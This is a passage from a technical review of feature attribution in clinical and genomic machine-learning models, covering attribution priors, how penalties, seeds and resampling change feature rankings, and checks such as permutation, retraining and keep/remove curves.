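| Ridge, all layers | 13.1 | 31.0 |
| Gini on slopes | 15.1 | 12.6 |
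| Ridge on expected gradients | 16.6 | 35.4 |
| Dropout (random units off during training) | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| Lasso on slopes | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| Gini and lasso on expected gradients | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The differences are statistically significant except in the last row, where adding a lasso term to the Gini prior made no clear difference. But a small p-value doesn't mean a large advantage. When the Gini prior is compared with the lasso on all layers, the p-value for accuracy is 0.000025, but a $T$ of 4.3 over 200 repetitions means that the Gini prior's average advantage was only 0.31 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, the Gini prior was more accurate in about 62% of the repetitions and did better on sparsity in about 87%.

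The 200 repetitions also draw on one survey and almost the same test patients, so they show that the result is stable within this dataset but not whether it holds in other hospitals. All the competing models were neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simple logistic regression with a lasso penalty would have done as well with 100 patients.

The table doesn't quite support the conclusion that penalising attributions works better than penalising weights. The network did clearly worse with a lasso penalty on expected gradients than with the Gini prior, and probably worse than with a lasso penalty on weights. ($T$ compares each penalty only with the Gini prior, so it can't rank the others exactly.) The Gini prior's advantage seems to require both the Gini coefficient and expected gradients. The list doesn't include a Gini penalty on weights, which would have shown how much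 of the advantage comes from the Gini coefficient alone.

Erion's (2021) doctoral thesis, *New AI Frameworks for Real-World Clinical Prediction*, includes charts of the 20 highest-ranked columns for each penalty, averaged over the repetitions. In the chart for the Gini prior, 13 of the 20 columns record only that a laboratory value, such as uric acid or calcium, was blank. Several of them seem to rank just below age. The chart for the lasso on all layers contains none of these columns, and has blood pressure, serum albumin and similar measurements instead.

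Missing results can carry information about a patient. But in a survey they may equally reflect who was invited for which tests, and a hospital with different routines would have a different pattern of missing results. The Gini prior may have made the network more accurate on this survey partly by concentrating on columns that contain little information about the body. The chart for the Gini prior also runs to 1.2, while the one for the lasso runs to 0.25, which is consistent with the Gini penalty limiting only relative sizes.

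### A replication with faster attributions

Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same survey data with a cheaper attribution method. They removed the constants $b_k$ and $c$ from the network. Since $\max(0,\alpha z)=\alpha\max(0,z)$ for any positive $\alpha$, such a network satisfies $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$. The slope is then the same at every point on the line from zero to the patient, so the integral is just the slope at the patient:

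$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,0)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A single gradient calculation gives the exact integrated gradients, without sampling. When the features are standardised, the zero baseline represents a patient with the average value of every feature.

With the same Gini penalty, this method gave a higher area under the ROC curve than the other methods that need only one gradient calculation, including expected gradients with one reference. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match it and did slightly better with more. Removing the constants barely changed the accuracy of the unpenalised network.

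The result qualifies the claim that one reference is enough. That claim depends on noise averaging out over thousands of steps, but here there were only 100, because each step used all 100 training patients and training lasted 100 passes through the data. A developer with a small clinical table should probably use more references, which takes little extra computation when there are few patients.

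Results on gene data support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Supplement to Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (2020) compares four attribution methods within another attribution prior. Expected gradients gave the lowest prediction error for both leukaemia drug response and an Alzheimer's marker, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Hesse and colleagues assume that a prior works better the more faithfully its attributions reflect the model, and they treat the gain in accuracy as support for this. That is plausible, but a penalty can also improve accuracy by limiting how closely the network fits noise. The area under the ROC curve measures only how well the network ranks patients, so it would not reveal, for instance, that a network without constants has to give the exactly average patient a log-odds of 0, which is a 50% chance of surviving.

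### Do sparse attributions mean that the model depends on few features?

Erion and colleagues argue that attributions are a better target than weights because a feature with small first-layer weights or small slopes can still strongly affect the output. They say a feature with zero attribution is much less likely to have any effect. The rescaling and saturation examples support both points, and an attribution prior acts on the function itself. A developer who wants a network to depend less on certain features therefore has good reason to try one.

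It is harder to justify using the resulting attributions as evidence that the network depends on few features. Concentrated attributions are informative in an ordinary network because training did not aim to produce them. After training with a Gini prior, they mainly show that the optimisation succeeded. The network may have become simpler, or it may have lowered the penalty in some other way, such as by increasing its largest attribution.

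A feature that the model uses can also get zero attribution because its positive and negative slopes cancel. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the values of the two laboratory tests from the second section, which are always both normal or both raised. The function $f=-0.5a+0.5b+ab$ gives the same outputs as the table there. On the line between the two kinds of patient, the slope for $a$ is $b-0.5$, which averages zero. Expected gradients therefore gives the first test zero for every patient, although changing that test alone moves the output by 0.5. Nothing suggests that the survival networks did this, but the Gini penalty would not have discouraged it. Developers can also train models to show misleading attributions.

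Even without such tricks, a near-zero attribution doesn't mean that the model excludes the feature, because the Gini prior doesn't set weights to exactly zero. If 113 of the 118 columns each have a mean absolute attribution of 0.005, they look negligible on a chart, but they add up to 0.57. In a patient for whom most of these attributions have the same sign, the columns together contribute as much as 11 years of age in the example network.

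Erion and colleagues suggest that sparse models could save money by predicting risk from only a few laboratory tests. But their network still takes all 118 columns as input, including those with near-zero attributions. A hospital would save money only after someone removed those columns and showed that the network still predicts well without them.

The sparsity comparison in the survival experiment has a further problem. It used the Gini coefficient of expected gradients, which the prior had optimised, whereas the other networks had minimised something else. Suppose one network uses three of its ten features equally and excludes the rest, giving a Gini coefficient of 0.7. Another has a mean absolute attribution of 0.91 for one feature and 0.01 for each of the other nine, giving 0.81. By this measure the second network is sparser, although it depends on all ten features and the first depends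 on three.

The reported advantage in sparsity may still be real, since the gap was large and may well have appeared under other measures too. The problem doesn't affect the accuracy results, because the penalty didn't use the test patients' outcomes.

The drug-response experiment in the same paper shows the difference between the two kinds of evidence. Erion and colleagues penalised differences in attribution between genes that a biological database lists as interacting. The network predicted drug response better than one without the prior, and a randomly rearranged database gave no such improvement, which is good evidence that the biological information helped. The network's top-ranked genes also included more genes known to be relevant to leukaemia. But Erion and colleagues point out that the penalty spreads credit among related genes, so the more plausible ranking is partly a product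 of the penalty.

One way to reduce the circularity is to measure the result with an attribution that training did not optimise. Erion and colleagues trained an image network to have smoother expected gradients and found that its integrated gradients and plain slopes also looked clearer. They concluded that the network itself had changed. All three methods use the same slopes, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement is still better evidence of such a change than expected gradients alone.

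## How penalty strength and retraining change the reported ranking

Even an exact attribution describes only the network it was computed from. If the developers retrain with a stronger penalty, another random seed or a few different patients, they get a new network, which may predict equally well but produce a different feature ranking. The published chart usually comes from one of these networks or from an average over several.

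### Two blood tests that measure nearly the same thing

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and haematocrit is the share of blood volume that red cells occupy. They rise and fall together, so each adds very little information to a model that already has the other. Suppose their correlation is 0.98, and a linear model predicts a recovery score from both and from serum albumin, which is independent of them. All variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one sample of patients, the recovery score has a correlation of 0.60 with haemoglobin, 0.59 with haematocrit and 0.42 with albumin. In a second sample, the correlations for haemoglobin and haematocrit are swapped. With 250 patients, chance alone typically produces a difference of this size.

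Each model below minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty. The L2 (ridge) penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

| Penalty | Sample | Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | Albumin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | first | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| None | second | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| L2 | first | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
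| L2 | second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Lasso | first | 0.50 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Lasso | second | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

If the features are normally distributed, their mean absolute SHAP values are proportional to these weights, so a SHAP chart would rank them in the same order. All six models explain between 51% and 53% of the variation in new patients' recovery scores, which have a correlation of 0.595 with each red-cell test. Yet haemoglobin ranks first in two models, second in one and last in three, including one that excludes it.

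The penalties differ in how they treat a divided weight. Replacing one weight of 0.5 with two weights of 0.25 halves the sum of squares, from 0.25 to 0.125, but leaves the sum of absolute values at 0.5. The L2 penalty therefore spreads the weight over both tests. The lasso gains nothing from spreading it, so the slightly better fit of one test decides. Once that test is in the model, the other would improve the fit by too little to pay for its own penalty. (A strength of 0.1 is just enough for this. A weaker lasso would leave a small weight on the second test.)

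The L2 penalty also changes the ranking within a single sample. In the first sample, haemoglobin ranks above albumin without the penalty and below it with the penalty, because the penalty splits the weight for red-cell information between two columns. The two red-cell tests together still have more weight than albumin. A group lasso with both tests in one group would keep or remove them together, but a chart would still show a separate bar for each.

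The random seed can also change which of two correlated features ranks higher. In a linear model with two identical columns and no penalty, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and the best fit needs a sum of 0.6, they end at 0.5 and 0.1. A seed that swaps the starting weights also swaps the final ones. If the columns instead have a correlation of 0.98, the data do affect the gap between the weights, but the gap settles 99 times more slowly than the sum, so training may well stop first. An L2 penalty on a linear model removes this dependence on the seed if training runs to the end, because the penalised loss then has a single minimum. The lasso doesn't remove it for identical columns, because splitting a positive weight between them in any proportion gives the same penalised loss, as long as neither part is negative. A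 network with hidden layers can have many minima, and it may rely mainly on haemoglobin at some and haematocrit at others.

All these explanations can be faithful to their models. The two lasso models, for example, depend on different columns, and only one would go wrong if the haematocrit analyser drifted. But a test's absence from either model's chart doesn't mean that the test is uninformative about the patient.

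### Ten thousand cancer classifiers

Bensmail (revised October 2026) measured how much penalty strength matters on real data, using 9,186 tumour samples and 727 normal tissue samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of cancer data. Logistic regressions with an L2 penalty distinguished tumour from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail randomly split the data into training and test sets 100 times and fitted 100 models to each split, with penalty strengths spanning a factor of a million. Within a split, all 100 models were trained on the same samples and each had a unique best set of weights, so they differed only because of their penalty strengths.

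Mean accuracy was 98.4% overall and differed by 0.21 percentage points between the strongly and weakly penalised models. Bensmail treats models within one point of each other as equally accurate. That tolerance is generous when only 1.6% of predictions are wrong, and the strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. Still, few developers would expect models whose accuracy differs by a fifth of a percentage point to have different explanations.

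The explanations differed between strongly and weakly penalised models. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of a patient's row. It ranked the gene HMGCS2 in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly penalised models, but in none for the weakly penalised ones. For the gene CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. Averaged over each end of the penalty range, the two top-50 lists shared about 34 genes. The SHAP ranking also changed gradually with penalty strength.

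Many genetics papers report an average over several models, and Bensmail also simulated this practice. Each of 50 simulated researchers drew ten splits, took ten penalty strengths from a grid spanning a factor of 1,000, averaged the 100 resulting explanations and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports. Only one of the ten strengths lay in the range where the genes specific to the strongest penalties rank high, so the other nine dominated the average.

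Bensmail found that shifting the grid of penalty strengths changed the reported genes. For each of 350 imaginary researchers, whose grids were in seven positions, Bensmail identified the fitted model whose top 50 genes best matched the researcher's report. That model's penalty strength had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the centre of the researcher's grid. Two grids whose centres were a factor of 1,000 apart differed in mean accuracy by no more than 0.06 points. But if the researchers set aside the 25 genes that rank high at every strength and chose ten others for laboratory work, the two grids agreed on only 2.4 of the ten on average. When papers mention the grid at all, they usually describe it as a tuning detail.

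Bensmail's main experiment uses neither a sparse penalty nor a neural network. All 10,000 models use all 1,000 genes, because an L2 penalty never removes one. The experiment's numbers, and its finding that the more strongly penalised models had more reproducible genes, therefore don't carry over to a clinical network with a group lasso. It still shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can rank genes differently even when each has a unique solution, and a network has more ways to vary. With a lasso, one would expect features to drop out altogether as the penalty gets stronger, as one of the blood tests does, but Bensmail did not test this.

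The study also did not establish that correlated genes cause the disagreement between explanations. In a synthetic test with two interchangeable copies of one signal, the first copy's share of the attribution ranged from about 5% to 98% across groups of models, so duplication alone can produce such disagreement. Compressing the real data to 50 or 100 uncorrelated combinations of genes made the explanations nearly identical, while accuracy stayed almost the same. This is consistent with correlation being the cause, but compression also discards most of the data's variety, which could have made the explanations agree by itself.

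### Other seeds and other patients

Bensmail also trained a deep network 100 times on each split, changing only the seed. Most of these networks had similar SHAP explanations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86 between pairs (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). But 95 of the 100 splits contained at least one pair with negative similarity. In a small minority of networks, the explanation seemed to be reversed, though accuracy was almost the same.

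These reversals may not be real changes in how the networks classify. The networks have two outputs, one for tumour and one for normal tissue, and only the difference between them determines the probability. One network might output $x$ for tumour and $-x$ for normal tissue, while another outputs $-x$ for tumour and $-3x$ for normal tissue. The difference is $2x$ in both, so they give every patient the same probability, but the SHAP values of $x$ for the tumour output have opposite signs. Bensmail applied SHAP only to the tumour output. LIME, applied to the probability, found no separate minority. A developer whose network has two outputs can avoid the problem by computing attributions for the difference between them.

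In a smaller experiment, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021, *Partial Order in Chaos*) trained five networks on 1,000 simulated rows with four features, and the networks disagreed on how to rank the first two. These two features had a correlation of 0.75 and were interchangeable in the formula for the outcome. For a row in which both had the same value, four networks gave the second feature a larger SHAP value and one gave the first a larger value. That one network had the second-lowest test error of the five, so there was no reason to dismiss it as a poor fit.

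Changing the training patients can have a much larger effect. Bensmail reconstructed Lewis and Kemp's 2021 workflow, which uses 22,835 genes to predict whether a tumour resists radiation, and refitted it on 20 resamples of the 915 tumours. Any two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes. Each refit had its own test patients, so the differences could have come from explaining different patients. But when Bensmail explained one refit on two separate sets of 40 patients, the top-50 lists shared about 47 genes. Two different refits explained on the same 40 patients shared about ten, so the disagreement came from the models.

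The refitted models differed in accuracy, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.745 to 0.883. The data also had 25 times as many genes as tumours, which gave the models far more interchangeable inputs than 30 clinical columns would. A hospital should therefore expect its model's ranking to vary less than this, but it can only find out how much the ranking varies by refitting the model.

The most accurate retrained model doesn't necessarily give the most trustworthy explanation. In *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, Janizek (2022) simulated outcomes so that the truly relevant features were known, then trained 20 models of each of three types on resamples of the same data. Across all three types, models with lower test error also ranked the relevant features higher. Among the 20 neural networks alone, the correlation between test error and how well they ranked these features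 was 0.02 on one dataset and −0.22 on another. Twenty networks are too few to rule out a moderate link, but test error was clearly a poor guide to choosing among them.

### What averages, ranges and agreed rankings can claim

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated features change places between models, no ranking can be faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. A complete ranking has to put either haemoglobin or haematocrit first. It must put haemoglobin first to be faithful to one lasso model and haematocrit first to be faithful to the other, so it can't be faithful to both. Existing remedies each give up one of these three properties.

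Suppose a developer refits the lasso model on four resamples. Haemoglobin has a score of 0.50 in two refits and is excluded from the other two, which give haematocrit 0.50 instead. Albumin scores 0.29 once and 0.35 once within each pair. The methods then report:

| Summary | Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | Albumin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Range | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.35 |
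| RoSHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

In each of the four models, one red-cell test ranks first, albumin ranks second, and the other red-cell test has no effect. The average instead ranks albumin first and the two red-cell tests equal second. If the hospital deploys the first refit, its doctors will see an averaged chart that lists haematocrit as a test the model uses, although the model excludes it.

SHAP values are additive, so averaging them over four models gives exactly the SHAP values of a model that outputs the mean of the four predictions, though the developer may never have built that combined model. Laberge and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Shaikhina and co-authors. It holds for signed values, but many papers average the mean absolute values instead, and those averages may not match the combined model. If a feature has a weight of 0.2 in one model and −0.2 in another,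 the combined model ignores it, but the averaged chart still gives it the same score as each separate model does.

Bensmail found the same problem on real data. In the radiation workflow, the refit that best matched the averaged list contained 23 of the list's 50 genes, and none of the 50 ranked in the top 50 in all 20 refits. In the experiment with penalty strengths, the best match contained 41 of the 50. But for 43 of the 50 imaginary researchers, the averaged list combined genes from the strong and weak ends of the penalty range more fully than any model they had fitted.

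Averaging is a good choice if the hospital deploys the combined model. Janizek explained ensembles in this way and found that the average cosine similarity between explanations from different resamples rose from 0.77 for single models to 0.98 for ensembles. The ensembles also ranked the truly relevant features higher on average. Stability alone wouldn't have shown that, because averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. If every refit of the kidney disease model from the first section relies on insulin prescriptions, the average does too. (Zou and Tian's GRIP2 averages over penalty strengths, with the aim of selecting features.)

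Some researchers keep only the features that rank high in most refits. In the example, a 70% threshold would remove both red-cell tests because each is present in only half the refits, even though every model depends on one of them. In the radiation workflow, Bensmail found that a 70% threshold left four genes and a 90% threshold usually left none.

A developer can make a narrower claim by reporting each feature's range of importance across good models. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a method by Fisher and co-authors that considers all models of one type whose performance passes a threshold, known as the Rashomon set, and reports the smallest and largest importance of each feature among them. In the table, haematocrit's range starts at 0, so at least one good model doesn't depend on it. Albumin's starts at 0.29, so every model fitted here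 depends on it. Four refits can't establish this for all good models, because another might not depend on albumin. Even a range over the complete set depends on the type of model and on how much loss of accuracy the developer tolerates. It also doesn't show where the deployed model lies within it, unless the developer marks this on the chart.

Laberge and colleagues rank one feature above another only if that order holds in all good models, and leave the other pairs unranked. In their simulated experiment, the order of the first two features varied among the five networks, but both ranked above the third and fourth in all five. The resulting ranking may be incomplete, but every comparison in it holds in each model considered, including the deployed one if it belongs to the set. Across the four lasso refits, the method leaves every pair of features unranked, because each red-cell test ranks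 above albumin in two refits and below it in the other two. If the developer first adds the red-cell tests together, the pair ranks above albumin in all four models.

Laberge and colleagues can search the set of good models only for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, not for neural networks. A developer can compare several retrained networks, but these may all give the same ranking even though another good network would give a different one.

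RoSHAP condenses the variation into one score per feature. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, refit the model on many resamples and add up each feature's absolute SHAP values over the patients left out of that resample. The score is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the feature's total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all of them. For haemoglobin in the example, using scores per patient instead of totals, $P_0=0.5$, $m=0.50$ and $s=0.25$, which gives 0.5. For albumin, $P_0=0$, $m=0.32$ and $s=0.03$, which gives 3.4. Albumin scores almost seven times as high, although a red-cell test has a larger effect in every refit. A high RoSHAP score means that a feature is consistently important across resamples. A low one may mean only that the feature has a close substitute.

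RoSHAP does well at separating signals from noise, the task Xiang and colleagues designed it for. They simulated 600 patients with 1,000 features, ten of which differed between the two outcome groups, and used models built from decision trees. With 1,000 resamples, RoSHAP placed eight of the ten in its top 12. A single SHAP run had signal features in its first four places but gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero. But they didn't build near-duplicate features into the simulation, so it didn't test the case where a low score is most misleading. The resampling also covers only variation in the data, and they leave variation between seeds to future work.

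A hospital that runs one network therefore needs attributions from the exact version it runs. The chart should show attributions from the refits beside them, to indicate which parts of the ranking would probably stay the same if the hospital retrained the model.

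## Checks that alter the inputs or weights of a fitted model

Attributions computed from the exact network that a hospital runs can still misstate what that network does. To find out, one can alter the network's inputs or weights and measure what follows. The common checks test different things:

| Check | What changes | What one measures | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | one feature's value in a patient's row | change in the output | dependence |
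| Permutation | one column, shuffled across patients | rise in prediction error | reliance |
| Deletion and retraining | the table, and therefore the network | accuracy of the new network | information in the data |
| Keep and remove curves | more and more features, in order of attribution | output or accuracy after each step | the order of the attributions |
| Weight randomisation | the learned weights | change in the attributions | whether the attributions reflect the model at all |

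None of them shows that a feature matters in the patient.

### Replacing one value

The example network outputs 1.8 for the 80-year-old with raised lactate and low blood pressure. Setting lactate to normal lowers the output to 1.0, so the network depends on lactate.

An unchanged output proves much less. Lactate makes no difference in the 70% of patients with normal blood pressure. If an analyst switched lactate in five randomly chosen patients, there would be a 17% chance that all five had normal blood pressure and the output never moved. A replacement test therefore needs many patients and several values, and a result of zero holds only for the rows the analyst tried. (An excluded feature is the exception, because the zero weights cover every possible row.)

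CellAudit, the audit method of Li and colleagues, includes this check. When they swapped the compound given to the cell-response model from the first section, its predictions stayed exactly the same, which indicated that the model did not use the compound. A faulty test could also leave the predictions unchanged, for example if the swapped values never reached the model, but two other results make that unlikely here. Replacing the measurements of untreated cells, which the model also received, lowered the correlation between its predictions and the measured responses by 0.20. In a comparison model that received only the compound, shuffling the compounds lowered the correlation by 0.011, so the test could detect use of the compound.

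Li and colleagues also inspected the source code and found the blocked path there. Reading the code can explain a zero result, but auditors still need to run the model, because one of the 48 models in the audit gave the same output for every compound even though its path looked sound in the code.

### Permutation importance and duplicate tests

Permutation importance is the name of the reliance test from the first section, which shuffles one column across patients and measures how much the prediction error rises. (Shuffling every column before averaging SHAP values, as in the second section, looks for dependence instead and doesn't use the outcomes.)

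The error should be measured on patients who were not in the training data. On the training patients, even a column that only helped the network fit noise, such as the last digit of the hospital number, would seem to matter.

Duplicate columns cause a bigger problem. Suppose two blood tests always give the same value, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a recovery score equals that value plus noise. One linear model gives each test a weight of 0.5, as an L2 penalty would encourage. Another gives the first test a weight of 1 and excludes the second, as a lasso might. (This ignores the shrinkage that either penalty would add.) The two models make identical predictions. The table shows how much each change adds to the mean squared error:

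| Change | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the first test | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shuffle the second test | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shuffle both in the same order | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the first test and retrain | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the second test and retrain | 0 | 0 |
| Delete both and retrain | 1 | 1 |

In the model with equal weights, shuffling one test moves the prediction only half as far as shuffling the pair, because the other test still holds the right value. The squared error therefore rises by only a quarter as much. With ten duplicates, each with a weight of 0.1, shuffling one would add only a hundredth of the error from shuffling all ten. A chart could then show the most useful measurement in the table as ten unimportant ones. Shuffling related columns together avoids this, but somebody has to decide which columns are related.

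Shuffling can also make a column look more necessary than it is. In the two-test network from the second section, no real patient has one raised result and one normal result. Shuffling the first test gives half the patients this combination and changes their output by 0.5. If the original outputs were perfectly accurate, this would add 0.125 to the mean squared error. Filling in the first test from the second would add no error, since the two always agree.

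One remedy is to shuffle only among similar patients. Li and colleagues did the equivalent in one of their datasets by replacing a compound only with others given at the same dose and in the same experimental context. This keeps the rows more realistic, but it measures only what the column adds to the features used for matching.

How much a model relies on an input also depends on who the patients are. Li and colleagues refitted fixed model designs on cells from an independent experiment. Knowing the dose still improved the predictions, but there was no longer evidence that knowing the compound did. A hospital that adopts a published design should therefore repeat the permutation test on its own patients.

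### Deleting a feature and retraining

Retraining without a feature avoids unrealistic rows because the new network never receives the column, but it also produces a different model. In the table, deleting either duplicate and retraining does not worsen predictions, whichever model one starts from, because the new model uses the test that is left. The retraining result therefore does not reveal that the model with weights of 1 and 0 relies entirely on the first test.

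Retraining without a column therefore measures whether that column contains information that this type of model cannot get from the others. This can help a hospital decide whether to stop ordering a blood test and train a new model, but it is a poor test of an attribution, which is supposed to describe the network already in use.

Retraining and shuffling give different errors even when applied to both tests. Retraining without the tests gives an error of 1, because the model has no information about the patient and predicts the average. Shuffling them gives an error of 2, because the model uses another patient's results as if they were this patient's.

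Accuracy may change when a network is retrained with another random seed, so a small drop after deletion means little unless the analyst retrains several networks both with and without the deleted features. The test can also mislead when it blanks out different features for different patients, according to each patient's attributions. In the example network, lactate has its largest SHAP value in patients with both raised lactate and low blood pressure. If the analyst blanks lactate only in these patients, the retrained network can learn that a blank means both signs are present. It may then predict as well as before, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the attributions had picked an unimportant feature.

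### Keep and remove curves

A remove curve starts from the patient's full row and removes features one at a time, beginning with the largest attribution. If the attributions are good, the output should fall quickly. A keep curve starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order, so good attributions should make the output rise quickly.

The software still needs a number for each removed feature. It can use the column's mean, resample values from other patients, or impute a value by predicting it from the features that remain. For the 80-year-old with both signs, the SHAP values are 1.0 for age, 0.416 for lactate, 0.336 for blood pressure and 0 for sodium, which gives this remove curve:

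| Features removed | Output with means | Average output with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| age | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| age, lactate | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| age, lactate, blood pressure | 0 | 0.048 |
| all four | 0 | 0.048 |

When features are removed in SHAP order and replaced with their means, the output has fallen by a total of 1.0, 1.64, 1.8 and 1.8 after the four successive steps. The average of these falls, 1.56, can serve as the remove score. Removing blood pressure before lactate gives 1.54, and removing sodium first gives 1.11. No order scores higher than the SHAP order for this patient.

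The two columns of outputs differ because the mean fill-in describes an impossible patient, with a lactate of 0.2 and a blood pressure of 0.3 on scales that allow only 0 and 1. The hidden unit that detects the combination stays off for this patient. Resampling uses whole values, and 6% of the altered rows have both signs. (Imputation would give the same results as the means here, because the features are independent.)

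These curves use only the order of the attributions. Attributions of 100, 2, 1 and 0 would get the same score of 1.56, although they would greatly exaggerate the importance of age. A high score is therefore evidence for the ranking, but not for the claim that lactate contributed 0.416 to the log-odds.

A keep test could show whether the survival network trained with the Gini penalty needs all its 118 columns. The test would keep the five highest-ranked columns, replace the values in the other 113 with their means, and measure accuracy on new patients. If accuracy stayed about the same, the hospital could enter those means itself instead of running the tests for those 113 columns.

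### Eighteen scores on synthetic data

Erion and colleagues used curves like these to compare expected gradients with other attribution methods, taking 18 scores from an earlier paper by Lundberg and co-authors. Each score combines one of two operations (keeping or removing features), one of three orderings (by positive, negative or absolute attribution) and one of three replacements for the missing features (means, resampled values or imputed values). The twelve scores based on positive or negative attribution track the model's output, so they concern dependence, while the six based on absolute attribution track its accuracy and so are closer to reliance.

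The data were synthetic, with 1,000 rows, of which 900 were for training and 100 for testing. There were 60 features, some of them in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome was a linear function of the features. Larger scores are better, and three of the 18 are enough to show the pattern:

| Attribution method | Keep positive, means | Remove positive, resampled | Keep absolute, imputed |
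|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 3.731 | 3.575 | 0.919 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.667 | 3.503 | 0.920 |
| Slopes | 0.096 | −0.098 | 0.887 |
| Random order | 0.033 | −0.100 | 0.715 |

Expected gradients ranked first on 17 of the 18 scores. On a second dataset with independent features, it ranked first or tied for first on all 18.

The slopes do barely better than a random order on the positive scores, but nearly as well as the other methods on the absolute score. In a linear model, a feature's slope is the same for every patient. It shows how strongly the output responds to the feature, but not whether a particular patient's value is above or below the mean, and so not whether that value raised or lowered the patient's output.

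Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000072 for the advantage over the next-best method. This is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses (19/262,144). Unlike coin tosses, the 18 scores are not independent, because they come from the same data and reuse the same attributions. A method that does better on one score will therefore tend to do better on the others. The margins are also small, less than 2% on the first score in the table.

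The benchmark was a fairly easy test of faithfulness because its outcome was linear. Attribution methods for networks disagree most when there is saturation or interactions, and a linear outcome has neither. The comparison did not include SHAP itself.

### What current benchmarks measure

Newer benchmarks for tabular models use similar ideas. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses five metrics, including the Faithfulness Estimate, which scores from −1 to 1 how well the attributions match the changes in prediction caused by perturbing features.

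For the 80-year-old, replacing one feature at a time with its mean lowers the output by 1.0 for age, 0.64 for lactate, 0.56 for blood pressure and 0 for sodium. The correlation between these drops and the SHAP values is 0.95. Unlike a remove curve, the correlation depends partly on the sizes of the attributions. But it doesn't change if all the attributions double, and it is close to 1 here even though lactate's SHAP value is a third smaller than the effect of replacing it.

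*TabSHAP* (2026) proposes an attribution method for language models that receive table rows as text. One of its comparisons uses the SHAP values of a separate tree-based model as a "proxy ground truth". Agreement with these values is weak evidence of faithfulness, because equally accurate models can depend most on different columns, as Bensmail found. If the language model uses different features from the tree-based model, a faithful attribution would score badly in this comparison.

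### When the test and the attribution fill in values alike

Marginal SHAP and resampling tests both fill in absent features with values from other patients. Each output in the resampled column of the remove curve is one of the averages $v(S)$ that the software uses to calculate SHAP values, so the test and the SHAP values will agree to some extent by construction.

The two-test network shows what this can hide. For a patient with both tests raised, marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to the second test and nothing to the first. The remove scores for the two possible orders are:

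| Order of removal | Average fall with resampling | Average fall with imputation |
|---|---|---|
| second test, then first | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| first test, then second | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The resampling check clearly favours the SHAP order. With imputation, the orders tie because the software correctly fills in the removed test from the remaining one. Conditional SHAP gives the two tests equal credit for the same reason, so its agreement with the imputation check is built in. Neither result shows which attribution is right.

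Replacing single values is more informative here, because it reveals the dependence on the first test that the SHAP value of zero conceals.

Erion and colleagues' 18 scores cover three ways of filling in values. Expected gradients did well with all three, so its success didn't come from one shared assumption. But the comparison included no method that fills in values conditionally, so it couldn't show whether such a method would have beaten the others on the imputed scores and lost to them on the resampled ones.

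A test that breaks correlations between inputs is reasonable for claims about what a network depends on, because it shows how the network responds when one input changes alone. For claims about accuracy in real patients, imputation is often closer to what would happen if a result were missing. A benchmark should therefore report how it filled in the values along with the score.

### Inaccurate estimates and unfaithful values

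A SHAP attribution may be poor because the software estimated the SHAP value badly, or because even the exact value misrepresents how the network depends on the feature. More computation can fix only the estimation error.

Until recently, it was hard to measure the estimation error in SHAP values for a network with more than about 20 features, because nobody could compute the exact values for comparison. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, VeriSHAP, that computes lower and upper bounds and proves that the exact marginal SHAP value lies between them.

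VeriSHAP groups the subsets of features instead of going through them one by one. In the example network, adding lactate for the 80-year-old gives a gain of 0.192 without blood pressure and 0.64 with it. Before any grouping, these two values are the tightest possible limits on lactate's SHAP value. VeriSHAP can then split the eight subsets into two groups, those with blood pressure and those without. The gain is constant within each group because age and sodium don't affect it. Each group has half the total weight, so both limits become (0.192 + 0.64)/2 = 0.416.

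In a real network, the gains aren't known in advance, so the software calculates the range of values that each layer can output for a group of subsets and passes these ranges to the next layer. If the final range is too wide, it splits the group again. For a linear model, the first calculation is exact. In the worst case, the splitting continues until each subset has its own group, and the method saves no computation.

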